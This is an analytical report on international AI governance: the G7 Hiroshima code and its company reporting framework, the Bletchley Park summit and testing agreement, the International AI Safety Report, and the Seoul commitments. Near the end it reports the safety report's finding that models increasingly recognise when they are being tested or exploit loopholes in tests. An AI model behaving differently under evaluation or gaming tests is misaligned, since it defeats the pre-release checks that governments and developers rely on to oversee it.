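Critics complained almost immediately that the text was vague. Forrester called it "Long On Good Intentions, Short On Detail And Substance" in an early assessment, *The G7 AI Guidelines*. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, who support the process, also concluded that a "lack of specificity" limits the code's practical use. They point out that the G7 never defined an advanced AI system, a definition that could depend on the computing power used in training, the size of the data set or the kinds of input a model accepts. They want a shared glossary, a common list of risks, and standard formats for company reports and sharing incidents.

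A developer may find that its new model is good at finding security holes in software. Under action 1 it should pay attention to this ability. The same paragraph adds that such abilities can have defensive uses and "might be appropriate to include in a system". Both points are sensible, and the developer has a good checklist of subjects to investigate, but it gets very little help deciding how capable is too capable, whether to limit access to the model, or whether to tell a government before release.

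Defenders answer that the G7 kept the code general on purpose. Callegari and Alaamer (2025) argue in *Diverging paths to AI governance*, a World Economic Forum article, that the process's flexible framework connects very different national approaches and offers them common ground. The Forum had joined the Partners' Community two months earlier. Habuka and Socol de la Osa add that a voluntary code can still have legal effects. Companies can refer to it in contracts, courts can consider it when deciding whether a company was negligent, and legislators can borrow from it. Japan built the principles for advanced systems into its AI Guidelines for Business in 2024.

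This answer suits governments, which need a text they can all accept, but it doesn't help the developer with the risky model. The two scholars also found a "high degree of interoperability" between the code and the policies of G7 members. That is limited evidence, because almost any serious AI policy will overlap with a text that recommends appropriate measures against risk. It would be stronger evidence if two regulators accepted the same test report.

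The other criticism is that seven rich countries and the EU drafted the code, while most of the world's population lives elsewhere. Callegari and Alaamer warn that governance models shaped outside the Global South could reinforce existing digital divides. Kenya's government, for example, might reasonably have given more weight to how well models work in Swahili, or to who pays for computing power, than to the risk of models copying themselves.

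Habuka and Socol de la Osa defend the G7's role on two grounds. Most companies that develop advanced AI are based in its member countries, so rules agreed there reach those companies and spare them duplicate compliance costs. The members are also all democracies, which is not true of all participants in the Bletchley summit or the United Nations, so they can write about human rights and the rule of law as well as safety.

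The argument about companies is strong, because a code without the United States would have missed most of the leading AI developers. But it shows only that the G7 can be effective. People in other countries who use these models bear some of the risks, and they had no representative in the talks. The argument about democracy also becomes harder to make as more countries join. In May 2025 the Friends Group included Brunei, an absolute monarchy, according to the member list in *Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group Meeting*, published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

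The Friends Group does not fully answer the complaint about legitimacy either, because it began six months after the code was finished. In October 2023 the G7 leaders told their ministers to consult developing and emerging economies, but they issued the code in the same statement. Other countries could then support the code or stay out. They could gain real influence through a revision, for example if Indonesia or Egypt proposed an amendment and got it adopted. The G7 calls the code a "living document" and promised to update it after consultation.

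### The process under Italy, Canada and France

After Japan's presidency ended in December 2023, the process depended on countries with their own priorities. Italy, which took over in 2024, gave it the most practical help. At Trento in March, G7 ministers agreed to develop tools for "monitoring the application of the Code of Conduct" by organisations that commit to it voluntarily, in a passage that CAIDP quotes. The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* recounts that the working group under Italy's presidency asked the OECD to identify suitable mechanisms. This request led to the reporting framework. In June, G7 leaders meeting in Apulia welcomed the support from countries outside the group.

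Canada's presidency in 2025 was mainly about growth. In their June statement at Kananaskis, titled "AI for Prosperity", the leaders planned to use the outcomes of the Hiroshima process "to foster trust" so that more businesses would adopt AI. CAIDP had urged them that month to turn the voluntary principles into enforceable law instead. At the ministers' December meeting in Montréal, the G7 (2025) declaration placed the process under the heading "Artificial Intelligence for Growth". The ministers recognised the role of the reporting framework and "the interest in its continued uptake", and asked the OECD to help users understand the reports, but did not mention the Friends Group. Their new products were a toolkit and a blueprint for small firms that want to use AI.

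Under France the process regained some prominence. The digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May 2026, and in their declaration the G7 (2026) put secure AI first among four priorities. They named cyberattacks and chemical, biological and radiological weapons as possible misuses, and promised a "pro-innovation approach" to the risks. On the process itself they chose their verbs carefully:

- They "acknowledge the Hiroshima AI Process".
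- They "commend the revised Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework" and recognise it as "a key multi-stakeholder platform".
- They "welcome the initiatives" of the Friends Group and the Partners' Community, the growth in members from developing countries, and the Action Plan.

The declaration does not mention the code of conduct by name. In 2023 the G7 called on developers to commit to the code, but in 2026 the ministers did not repeat that call and focused instead on how developers report on their conduct. Their praise for the reporting framework still supports the code indirectly, since companies use the framework to describe how they apply the code's eleven actions.

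The declaration is still relevant to whether agreement lasts, because the new American and British governments joined it. They reaffirmed the process and the practice of reporting more clearly than they did the code's wording.

The ministers also agreed to start discussions with the OECD and members of the international network of AI testing bodies on "mutual understanding and comparability of AI risk assessment frameworks". If those discussions led governments to accept results from one another's methods, they would address the code's main weakness, its lack of detail. In October 2026 the French chair of another ministers' meeting listed the reporting framework among existing work the G7 could use on frontier AI. The United States, home to most of the developers for whom the G7 wrote the code, takes over the presidency in 2027.

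## Company reports under the Hiroshima code

Companies report publicly on how they apply the Hiroshima code by answering an OECD questionnaire called the reporting framework. By the end of November 2026, 44 organisations had reported at least once, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The OECD does not verify the answers, so the reports are good evidence of what companies will say in public but much weaker evidence of what they do.

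### From the pilot to a published report

Seventeen organisations helped to shape the questionnaire for the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025, *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*). Leading developers therefore helped to write the questions they would later answer.

Twenty organisations from ten countries tested the draft between July and 6 September 2024, and G7 members saw the results on 18 September. The UK government listed the remaining work, which included comparing the draft with existing questionnaires to avoid duplicate work for companies and designing an online form. The framework opened on 7 February 2025, with a first deadline in mid-April.

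The first version had 39 questions in seven sections. The full text is in the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*.

| Section | Questions | Example of what organisations explain |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | How they test whether a model is fit to leave development |
| Risk management and information security | 8 | How they protect unreleased model weights |
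| Transparency reporting | 5 | Where their training data comes from |
| Governance and incident management | 8 | How they share information about incidents |
| Content authentication and provenance | 2 | Whether they label or watermark AI-generated content |
| Research and investment in safety | 4 | What they spend effort on, such as security or bias |
| Human and global interests | 4 | How they support digital literacy |

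Only one question, on whether the organisation uses incident reports to identify risks, requires a yes-or-no answer. The others are open-ended, and there is no page limit.

Companies, universities, public bodies and charities can all submit reports if they develop or deploy advanced AI. The OECD defines advanced AI so broadly that Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea reported, as did OpenAI. But the organisation must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adheres to the OECD's AI Recommendation. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation by the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, found that this rule excluded organisations from 13 countries, including Indonesia, Kenya and Thailand, whose governments support the Hiroshima process as members of its Friends Group.

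Before publishing a report, OECD staff check only that the organisation comes from an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work, according to the questions and answers in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. They do not assess the substance of the answers. The organisation attests that the information is accurate to the best of its knowledge. The OECD then publishes the answers in full and lists the organisation, with its logo, under a "HAIP Brand". The listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the code.

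### Who has reported

Published participation figures are easy to misread because they measure different things. The table uses the publication dates in the OECD's register of reports.

| Date | Reports | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| End of April 2025 | 19 | First version |
| September 2025 | 20 | First version; the sample for the OECD's analysis |
| End of December 2025 | 25 | First version, final total |
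| 2 October 2026 | 31 | Version 2.0 only |
| 19 November 2026 | 35 | Version 2.0 only |

The OECD's 2025 analysis covered 20 of the 25 reports. The other five came out between October and December, after the OECD had published its findings. The framework's home page, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, gives the impression that the analysis covered all 25.

The 31 reports of October 2026 are separate from the earlier 25. Sixteen came from organisations that had reported before and fifteen from newcomers. Nine of the original 25 organisations had not filed again by the end of November. Participation therefore looks less stable than the rise from 25 to 31 suggests.

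No French organisation reported in the first round, but nine did in October 2026, more than from any other country. France's G7 presidency probably helped recruit them. Japan had seven, the same number as in April 2025, as 春夏冬 noted. Neither round included an organisation listed as British or Italian, although the framework was Italy's main contribution to the process.

| Developer | First version | Version 2.0, by the end of November 2026 |
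|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Probably |
| Amazon | Yes | No, though it pledged to |
| Cohere | No | Yes |
| Mistral AI | No | No, though it pledged to |
| Meta | No | No |
| xAI | No | No |

Google has probably filed a second report. The register has an American entry with no company name, which is also how Google's 2025 report appears. No Chinese developer has reported in either round.

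Pledges to report have been a poor predictor of which organisations do so. When version 2.0 of the reporting framework opened in May 2026, 57 organisations had pledged to use it, according to the Japanese communications ministry's guide for participants, *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (総務省, 2026). Six months later, fewer than half of the organisations the OECD had named as pledging had a report in the register, while Anthropic, which the OECD had not named, had one.

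### What the OECD found in the first twenty reports

The OECD published its analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, in September 2025 and called the results "preliminary insights". It compared the answers theme by theme across the seven sections but did not check whether they were true. The sample included technology and telecommunications companies, consultancies, research bodies and a school.

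Organisations mostly sorted risks by likelihood and severity, or by type, such as privacy or disinformation. Many combined measurements, such as bias scores, with expert judgement. Developers of very capable models had also set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they add safeguards. The OECD (2025) noted in its press release that larger technology firms had more advanced practices, especially for risks to society as a whole.

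The answers were most alike on testing. Many organisations reported red-teaming, and some used AI tools to test other AI systems. Many also brought in outside experts, although Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications found some that did not. Organisations often ran tests in an environment separate from the one customers use, and some companies released a system to a small group before widening access.

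Most organisations said they use incident reports. Many had channels for outsiders to report problems, and some paid rewards for finding flaws. The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, an earlier review of the first 19 reports, found that several companies also published updates on incidents or belonged to groups that share information about threats.

The gap between written disclosure and technical measures was widest in content provenance, or showing where a piece of content came from. Most organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, usually through a notice or their terms of use. Far fewer had watermarks or cryptographic signatures, which can stay with an image after someone copies it, and those that did were mainly large firms.

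The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises its findings with words such as "most" and "many", without giving numbers. In a sample of 20 organisations, "many" could mean eight or eighteen. The findings therefore show which practices are common among organisations that chose to report, but can't serve as a baseline for measuring progress.

The reports offer some evidence that company practices are converging, since companies in several countries described similar checks in answer to the same questions. But the Hiroshima code may not be the cause. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, a comment for the regulatory news service MLex, pointed out that companies stressed EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. A company that has to prepare for the AI Act can reuse that work in a voluntary report for the G7.

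### Two answers to the same question

In the first version, question 1c asked organisations to describe how they test whether a model is fit to move beyond development. Such testing is central to the code's first action. OpenAI and Anthropic both answered on 15 April 2025.

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) has five paragraphs on testing. OpenAI wrote that it uses human and automated red-teaming. Before launching GPT-4o, it worked with more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages and had backgrounds in 29 countries. The testers had access to successive versions of the model over several months. OpenAI also named the American and British AI safety institutes and two private evaluators, METR and Apollo, as outside testers, and linked to documents describing some of their results.

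Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) gives a one-sentence answer that refers readers to the "Internal and External Risk Assessments" section of the Transparency Hub on the company's website.

OpenAI described who did the testing and roughly how much effort went into it, and readers can check some of this against other publications. Its answer leaves out how many serious problems the testers found and whether any of them delayed the launch. Elsewhere in the report, OpenAI set out a rule that a model with a "High" capability score needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, but OpenAI itself decides what is sufficient.

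Anthropic's answer links to its website, which may well have more detail than OpenAI's report, so the answer doesn't show that Anthropic tested less. Keeping one public page up to date is a sensible way to deal with many overlapping questionnaires, but it means the linked page changes after the report is published. A later version of Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes a framework for complying with SB 53, a Californian law on frontier AI signed in September 2025, five months after the report. Someone who follows the link today can't tell from the report what Anthropic was promising or doing in April 2025.

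Bogen and colleagues studied 24 company reports and found that a third relied heavily on links. Large developers under intense public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail than smaller firms, although they had more staff to write the answers.

OpenAI and Anthropic both answered "yes" to the question about incident reports. Their answers reveal almost nothing, because neither company had to explain which reports it used or what it changed as a result. A stricter format makes reports easier to compare, but it can leave out the details that would make the comparison useful.

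### Version 2.0 and the appeal to small firms

The first participants complained that the questionnaire was hard to fill in. Some did not know whether to describe one model or the whole company, or whether to answer as a developer or a user of AI. Ema and colleagues found that one report ran to about 10 pages and another to about 60. Participants asked for clearer guidance, structured answers and separate questions for different kinds of organisation.

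Version 2.0, which the OECD (2026) launched in Paris on 28 May 2026, met several of these requests:

- Organisations choose from set answers for some questions and add text for others.
- Model developers, application developers and deployers can each concentrate on the questions that fit their role.
- Organisations can refer to tools in an existing OECD catalogue.
- The questions take account of newer technology, including AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

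The seven sections stayed the same, though some questions within them changed. The OECD will use reports that arrived by 1 September 2026 in its next analysis.

The new version is aimed particularly at small and medium-sized firms. Of the 24 organisations that Bogen and colleagues studied, 18 had at least 250 employees. Smaller ones often had no staff to spare for the work. A firm that builds a product on someone else's model may not know how the developer trained or tested that model. Some specialised firms assumed that the framework was only for the makers of large models.

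The OECD's main public argument for including organisations other than frontier developers is economic. Its deputy secretary-general, Yasushi Masaki, said in a press release that letting more organisations show their practices would help large and small firms in many industries to adopt AI (OECD, 2026). This fits the G7's turn towards growth and small businesses under Canada's presidency in 2025. There was also a practical reason to include them, because there are few frontier developers and most of those willing to report had already done so. The framework could grow quickly only by attracting other kinds of organisation.

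Small firms can gain from taking part, because a report puts an unknown start-up on the same public list as Microsoft. Some early reports from smaller organisations mixed useful detail with promotion. Customers may also learn from these reports how a supplier handles their data.

However, the extra reports add little to the oversight of frontier AI. RATP, which runs public transport in Paris, reported in October 2026. It can explain how it chooses and monitors the AI systems it uses, but it can't determine whether the newest models from OpenAI or Google give dangerous help with a cyberattack. A report from Meta or xAI would be more useful for overseeing frontier AI than twenty from companies that use other companies' models.

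### The case for and against voluntary reports

When the framework opened, the OECD (2025) said that companies could now provide "comparable information" about how they manage risk. Business at OECD, which represents employers, supported the framework in its *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025), welcoming the common format and arguing that consistent expectations help companies that operate in several countries. Without a common format, a customer or an official has to search each company's website and guess which documents deal with the same subject.

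Supporters also argue that filling in the form improves discipline inside a company. Ema and colleagues interviewed staff at 11 of the first 19 organisations to report, and many said the work had made departments coordinate and agree on who was responsible for what. This is plausible, because a lawyer who has to describe the testing process must first ask the engineers. But most of the interviewees had written the reports themselves, and so had reason to think the effort worthwhile. Some said they had mainly reorganised information that was already public, so their reports made it easier to find but disclosed little that was new.

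The main weakness of the reports is that companies describe themselves. Most of the reports that Bogen and colleagues read did not clearly separate what a company already did from what it planned or was piloting. Few gave figures, such as error rates, that would show whether a safeguard worked. Some of the evaluation's sharpest criticism was of large developers, even though Google, Microsoft and Amazon are donors to Brookings.

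Companies also choose whether to report. A company with poor testing can decline, and outsiders can't distinguish it from one that tests carefully but wants to avoid the paperwork. The reported practices are therefore likely to be better than those of the industry as a whole.

The only penalty is removal from the HAIP Brand list. The OECD may delist an organisation that gives false information, acts in a way that conflicts with its report or fails to report for more than a year. The OECD does not check the substance of reports, so it relies largely on others to discover the first two problems. The third ground is easy to apply. By the end of November 2026, all nine organisations that had not reported again were past the one-year limit, and their old reports were still in the register.

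Companies and their critics disagree most about how far outsiders should compare the reports. When Ema and colleagues showed a sample ranking at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, some participants objected strongly. The OECD later reported the argument that rankings could "penalise honesty" and deter companies. This is a fair concern, because a company that admits to a failed test could score below one that writes only generalities. But comparison is one of the framework's stated purposes, and a customer choosing between two suppliers will rank their reports anyway. Wang and colleagues scored companies on the White House pledges without needing their consent, and others could do the same here. A good scoring method would give companies credit for admitting failures.

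On balance, a voluntary report is worth having if its answers are specific and included in the report itself. A dated statement, such as OpenAI's account of its GPT-4o testing, gives journalists, customers and courts much more to hold the company to than a link to a page the company can rewrite. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies put their answers in the report and disclose which parts an independent auditor has reviewed. They also suggest that governments in the Friends Group consider giving credit for good reports when they buy AI systems, which would give companies a financial reason to report well while keeping the framework voluntary.

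## The Bletchley Park summit, November 2023

Under the Hiroshima code, companies test their own models and write their own accounts of the tests. At the AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, Britain tried to give governments a part in the testing. On the first day, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. On the second day, ten of those countries and the EU agreed with leading developers to work together on testing new models before release. Britain also commissioned a scientific assessment that became the International AI Safety Report.

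### Why Britain wanted another forum

Britain already belonged to the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI. According to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, by Michael Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), these bodies either dealt mainly with other aspects of AI or consisted of advanced economies. CSIS counted nine countries at the summit that belonged to none of the three: China, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates.

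The UK government deliberately kept the agenda narrow. In *AI Safety Summit* (2023), its introduction to the event, it focused on two kinds of risk. The first was misuse, such as using a model to help with a biological attack or a cyberattack. The second was loss of control, in which advanced systems act against the values and intentions that people tried to give them. The government left misinformation, bias and mass automation to the OECD, the Global Partnership, the Council of Europe, the Hiroshima process and each country's own policies to avoid duplicating their work.

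The narrow agenda probably made agreement easier too. Nearly all the countries at the summit belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention, though Israel did not, and CSIS expected them to agree fairly easily on measures against developing such weapons. Agreeing on police surveillance would have been much harder with both the United States and China present.

In his speech of 26 October, *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), Sunak said that people need not lose sleep over humanity losing control of AI, which he placed among "the most unlikely but extreme cases". He still wanted governments to act rather than rely on companies "marking their own homework", because only the developers were testing their models and competition pushed them to build quickly. But he opposed early regulation, asking how anyone could write sensible laws for "something we don't yet fully understand". He therefore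 wanted to start with measures that would improve information without binding developers: a shared statement of the risks, an international expert panel, and tests by a new British AI Safety Institute.

### The argument over inviting China

Britain invited China to the summit during a row over alleged Chinese spying in the British parliament. The foreign secretary, James Cleverly, argued that Britain should protect its institutions, work with its partners and "engage where it is in the UK's national interest" (LBC, *UK invites China to AI safety summit despite parliamentary spying row*).

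City AM's *'No reasonable person' can expect China to play by AI rules* reported that Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor and fellow Conservative, wrote to him that she was "deeply disturbed" and asked him to withdraw China's invitation. The Independent quoted her argument that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control, and that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at such a summit. Sunak replied in his October speech that there could be "no serious strategy for AI without at least trying to engage" all the leading AI powers.

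Truss's objection would have been stronger if Sunak had been planning a treaty. The summit produced almost nothing that China could break, so Chinese bad faith would have done the other countries little harm. Sunak's argument suited the meeting he had planned, because a Chinese laboratory could release a dangerous model whatever Western governments agreed, and it was useful to find out whether Beijing recognised the same dangers. But China's presence also limited the conversation. CSIS observed that discussion of cyberattacks seemed to cover only non-state attackers, although many people in Washington working on AI and cybersecurity were worried about China itself.

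China sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice minister of science and technology. According to ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*, Wu called for developing countries to have more say and for AI technology to be publicly available "under open-source terms". CSIS found that the delegates were generally sceptical of openly available models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. The governments left open-source models out of the declaration.

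Accounts of the second day conflict. That day, Sandle, Coulter and colleagues reported for Reuters that the talks did not include China's representatives. According to The Japan Times (2023), China's science ministry said the next day that Wu had attended a ministerial meeting. The newspaper also reported that Britain had not listed China among the "like-minded" participants and that Wu was missing from the family photograph. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) also places Wu at the closed meetings of government leaders. So China probably took part on both days, but it endorsed only the first day's text.

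Neither government explained clearly why China stayed out of the testing agreement. When asked, Sunak said that Britain had wanted China to attend and sign the declaration, and that China had done both. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, had told Bloomberg TV that it might not be appropriate for China to join some sessions of like-minded countries. His remark suggests that Britain chose to leave China out.

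### What the signatories of the declaration agreed

The full text and the list of participants are in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Besides the European Union, the signatories were:

- in Europe, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom
- in Asia and the Pacific, Australia, China, India, Indonesia, Japan, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea
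- in the Middle East, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates
- in the Americas, Brazil, Canada, Chile and the United States
- in Africa, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda

Eighteen of the twenty governments that the United States had consulted in July 2023 signed the Bletchley Declaration. New Zealand joined them in October 2024, leaving Mexico as the only one of the twenty that had not signed.

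The signatories described frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", along with some specialised systems with harmful abilities. They wrote that substantial risks could come from intentional misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about AI amplifying disinformation. Earlier paragraphs of the declaration mention bias, privacy, fairness and human rights, but its plan for future work is about frontier AI.

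The Bletchley Declaration meets the test for convergence in wording because American and Chinese officials endorsed the same sentences about catastrophic harm. Sunak could fairly call it the first international statement of its kind.

The Bletchley Declaration, which no developer signed, states that companies building unusually powerful and potentially harmful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, including through testing and evaluations. It does not specify which tests to use or who should check them. It only encourages developers to be open, in a "context-appropriate" way, about their plans for measuring and reducing dangerous abilities.

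The governments used the verb "resolve" for their own promises. They resolved to:

- work together through existing international bodies on the broad range of AI risks
- intensify their cooperation on frontier AI and "as appropriate act"
- support an international network of research on frontier AI safety
- keep up a global dialogue on AI

The governments also set themselves a two-part agenda. They would identify risks that concerned all of them and build a shared scientific understanding of those risks, and they would build "respective risk-based policies across our countries". "Respective" means that each government writes its own policy. In the same sentence, they added that approaches "may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", a phrase they used twice. They also wrote "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times.

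The G7 had given its members similar freedom in the Hiroshima code two days earlier, but that code at least sets out eleven actions for developers. If a government signed the Bletchley Declaration and then passed no law, hired no testers and asked nothing of its companies, it would be hard to show that it had broken a promise. The declaration's only date is in its last sentence, where the governments "look forward to meeting again in 2024".

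### The smaller agreement on testing

The second day's agreement is in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement that Britain issued as chair.

| | Declaration, 1 November | Testing statement, 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | 28 countries and the EU | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US and the EU |
| Companies | None | Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI |
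| Responsibility for testing | Developers | Developers, with governments seeing that outsiders also test |
| Timing of tests | Not specified | Before and after release |
| Sharing of test results | No provision | Governments plan to share them with countries where the model will be in use |
| Duty to delay a release after a bad result | None | None |

Only ten countries and the EU are on the official list for the testing agreement, so eighteen of the declaration's 28 countries did not take part. The EU could speak for Ireland, the Netherlands and Spain, but nobody represented the other fifteen, including China, India and Brazil. No Chinese company took part either. Some accounts get this wrong, including *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (Cuéllar, 2023), which states that 28 governments, including China, joined a commitment on testing before release. Cuéllar made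 this mistake despite attending the summit as president of the Carnegie Endowment, which had advised Britain on parts of it.

The governments recognised that they have an "increasing role" in making sure that outsiders evaluate frontier models "developed within their countries". These tests should cover dangers to national security, public safety and society. Most of the responsibility therefore falls to the United States, with smaller shares for Britain, where Google DeepMind is based, and France, where Mistral AI is based. Australia and Singapore had few models to test, so they would benefit mainly from seeing other governments' results. The agreement doesn't restrict sharing to the governments that joined it, so Kenya could in principle receive results for a model sold in Nairobi, but only if the testing government thought it could share them "safely, securely and appropriately".

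The UK government's own accounts described firmer commitments than the joint statement did. In the joint statement, the participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests, and governments "plan, depending on their circumstances," to invest in the ability to run them. In the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the same participants "agreed to state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release, and the companies agreed to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models. The companies' promise is the most useful to a regulator, but they did not make it in the joint statement. The White House's July fact sheet had overstated the American pledges in a similar way.

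The smaller group agreed to more than the larger one. Its members accepted that governments should help ensure that outsiders test models before release, and they planned to work towards common methods and standards. The group included all the G7 countries and the home countries of most leading developers. Tests for national security dangers can produce information that the United States would not want to give to China, and the statement provides for cooperation between governments with "aligned interests and relevant capabilities". Trust and technical ability may explain the difference better than the number of governments does.

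Participants also discussed bolder ideas, which Britain recorded in the Chair's Summary without attributing them to anyone. Several said that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing. One suggestion was to presume a model dangerous until its developer proves it safe. Another was for governments to begin testing models during training. The participants left these ideas to the next summits, in South Korea and France. Britain had more immediate success with the companies, seven of which published safety policies just before the summit. Developers expanded this practice at Seoul in 2024. Britain and the United States also each announced an AI safety institute that week in November.

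### Criticisms at the time

Martha Bennett, an analyst at Forrester, told ITPro that the declaration would have no "real impact on how AI is regulated". She saw more substance in the EU's draft AI Act, Biden's executive order and the Hiroshima code. Britain's answer was partly that the summit did not need to repeat the code, which participants expected to "establish a baseline" for leading developers, according to the Chair's Summary. Sunak had also argued that governments should understand the technology before regulating it.

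Sunak's argument is a good reason not to write detailed safety standards too early, but a weaker reason to impose no duties at all, because requiring developers to share test results is one way for a government to learn. Biden had imposed such a requirement on leading developers two days before the summit opened.

Other critics thought Britain had chosen the wrong risks. More than 100 organisations and experts, including Amnesty International, Mozilla and trade union confederations from Britain, the United States and Europe, signed an open letter to Sunak. They objected to a focus on "remote 'existential risks'" when people were already losing jobs because of an algorithm or facing unfair profiling when they applied for a loan (quoted in Cantwell-Corn, 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*). US Vice President Kamala Harris made a similar point at the American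 embassy on the first day. She asked whether, when an elderly man lost his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, that was not "existential for him". Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had already complained in July that "frontier model" was a "moving-target term" that left existing models out of governance (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*).

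The organisers acknowledged present harms. In *Secretary of State speech to AI fringe*, the technology secretary, Donelan, said that some risks were "causing harm today". After the summit, the technology minister, Scully (2023), told Parliament in *Update on the AI Safety Summit* that participants had not regarded working on frontier risks and on existing harms as mutually exclusive. That is true in principle, but doing both depends on other forums producing results. The Council of Europe convention, one of the efforts Britain had pointed to, still had only one ratification three years later.

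The open letter also said that the "communities and workers most affected by AI" had been left on the margins of a "closed door event". According to CSIS, most civil society groups in London that week met at the British Library because they were not invited to the summit. The government replied that the discussion had to be small to be useful. It had planned for about 100 participants and ended up with about 150. It had also held four workshops with partners such as the Royal Society, and Donelan praised the unofficial "AI Fringe" events for making sure broader society was heard.

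A few critics attended the summit. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, an American research group, was there on both days and warned government leaders and company executives about "further entrenching the dominance of a handful of private actors" (Kak 2023, *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak*). But the governments published the declaration on the first day, so little said at the summit could have changed it. Trade unions could make their case at a fringe event but had no part in negotiating the text.

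### The International AI Safety Report

Sunak wanted an expert panel inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. The countries at the summit agreed to support a report on the state of the science, and Britain chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, to chair it. The UK government's *“State of the Science” Report* (2023) limited the experts to summarising existing research on frontier AI, without recommending policies.

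Each country nominates one adviser. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, a notice listing the panel's members, nominations come from the 30 countries invited to the summit and from the UN, the OECD and the EU. Some governments chose academics, while Canada chose its chief science adviser. The advisers comment on drafts and are supposed to promote the findings at home, but Bengio and the writing team decide what goes in the report. On the climate panel, by contrast, member governments approve the main summaries line by line. Leaving the decision to the writers protects them from political pressure, but it also lets a government nominate an adviser without accepting any of the findings.

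The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in February 2026. Between them the team issued shorter updates, such as Bengio (2025), in *Second Key Update*, on safeguards and risk management. The second edition's main conclusions were:

- AI capabilities kept improving, especially in mathematics, coding and working without supervision, but remained uneven.
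- Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025, because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.
- Criminals and groups linked to states were using AI in real cyberattacks.
- Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most risk management was still voluntary.
- Testing before release had become less reliable, because models more often recognised that they were in a test or exploited loopholes in it.

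The last finding is a problem for the Bletchley testing agreement, which relies on tests before release to reveal dangerous abilities. If a model behaves differently during a test, governments could carry out everything they planned in 2023 and still miss those abilities.

Bengio and colleagues also described an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early may adopt measures that don't work, while one that waits for proof may act too late. They narrowed the second edition to risks at the frontier and dropped subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright, partly to complement a new UN scientific panel with a broader remit, which Bengio also co-chairs. The panel's preliminary report of July 2026 covers fields from agriculture to child safety and describes a similar dilemma, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

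Governments circulate the safety report. British and Indian ministers wrote forewords to the second edition, and India planned to showcase it at the New Delhi summit. The Australian government republished it on an official website as *International AI safety report 2026*. But none of this shows that the report led a government to change a rule or a budget. Such influence would be hard to trace because the report recommends no policies that a government could adopt or reject.

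The report's backing has also changed. Its panel had members from 30 countries in November 2025 and 29 in the February 2026 edition. China is still on the list, and the United States is the only original signatory of the Bletchley Declaration missing from it. Bengio confirmed that the United States, which had supported the first edition, declined to back the second. The United States also objected strongly when the UN General Assembly approved the UN panel in February, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Britain has also changed government, but its testing institute still supplies much of the report's secretariat.

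## The Seoul summit of 2024 and the companies' safety commitments

South Korea hosted the second summit in the series in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, with Britain as co-chair. At the summit, sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks within limits. Each company would set its own limits and publish them in a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. Four more companies joined later. Twelve of the twenty had published a framework by March 2025, and the number was still twelve a year later. Several of the twelve have since loosened their frameworks.

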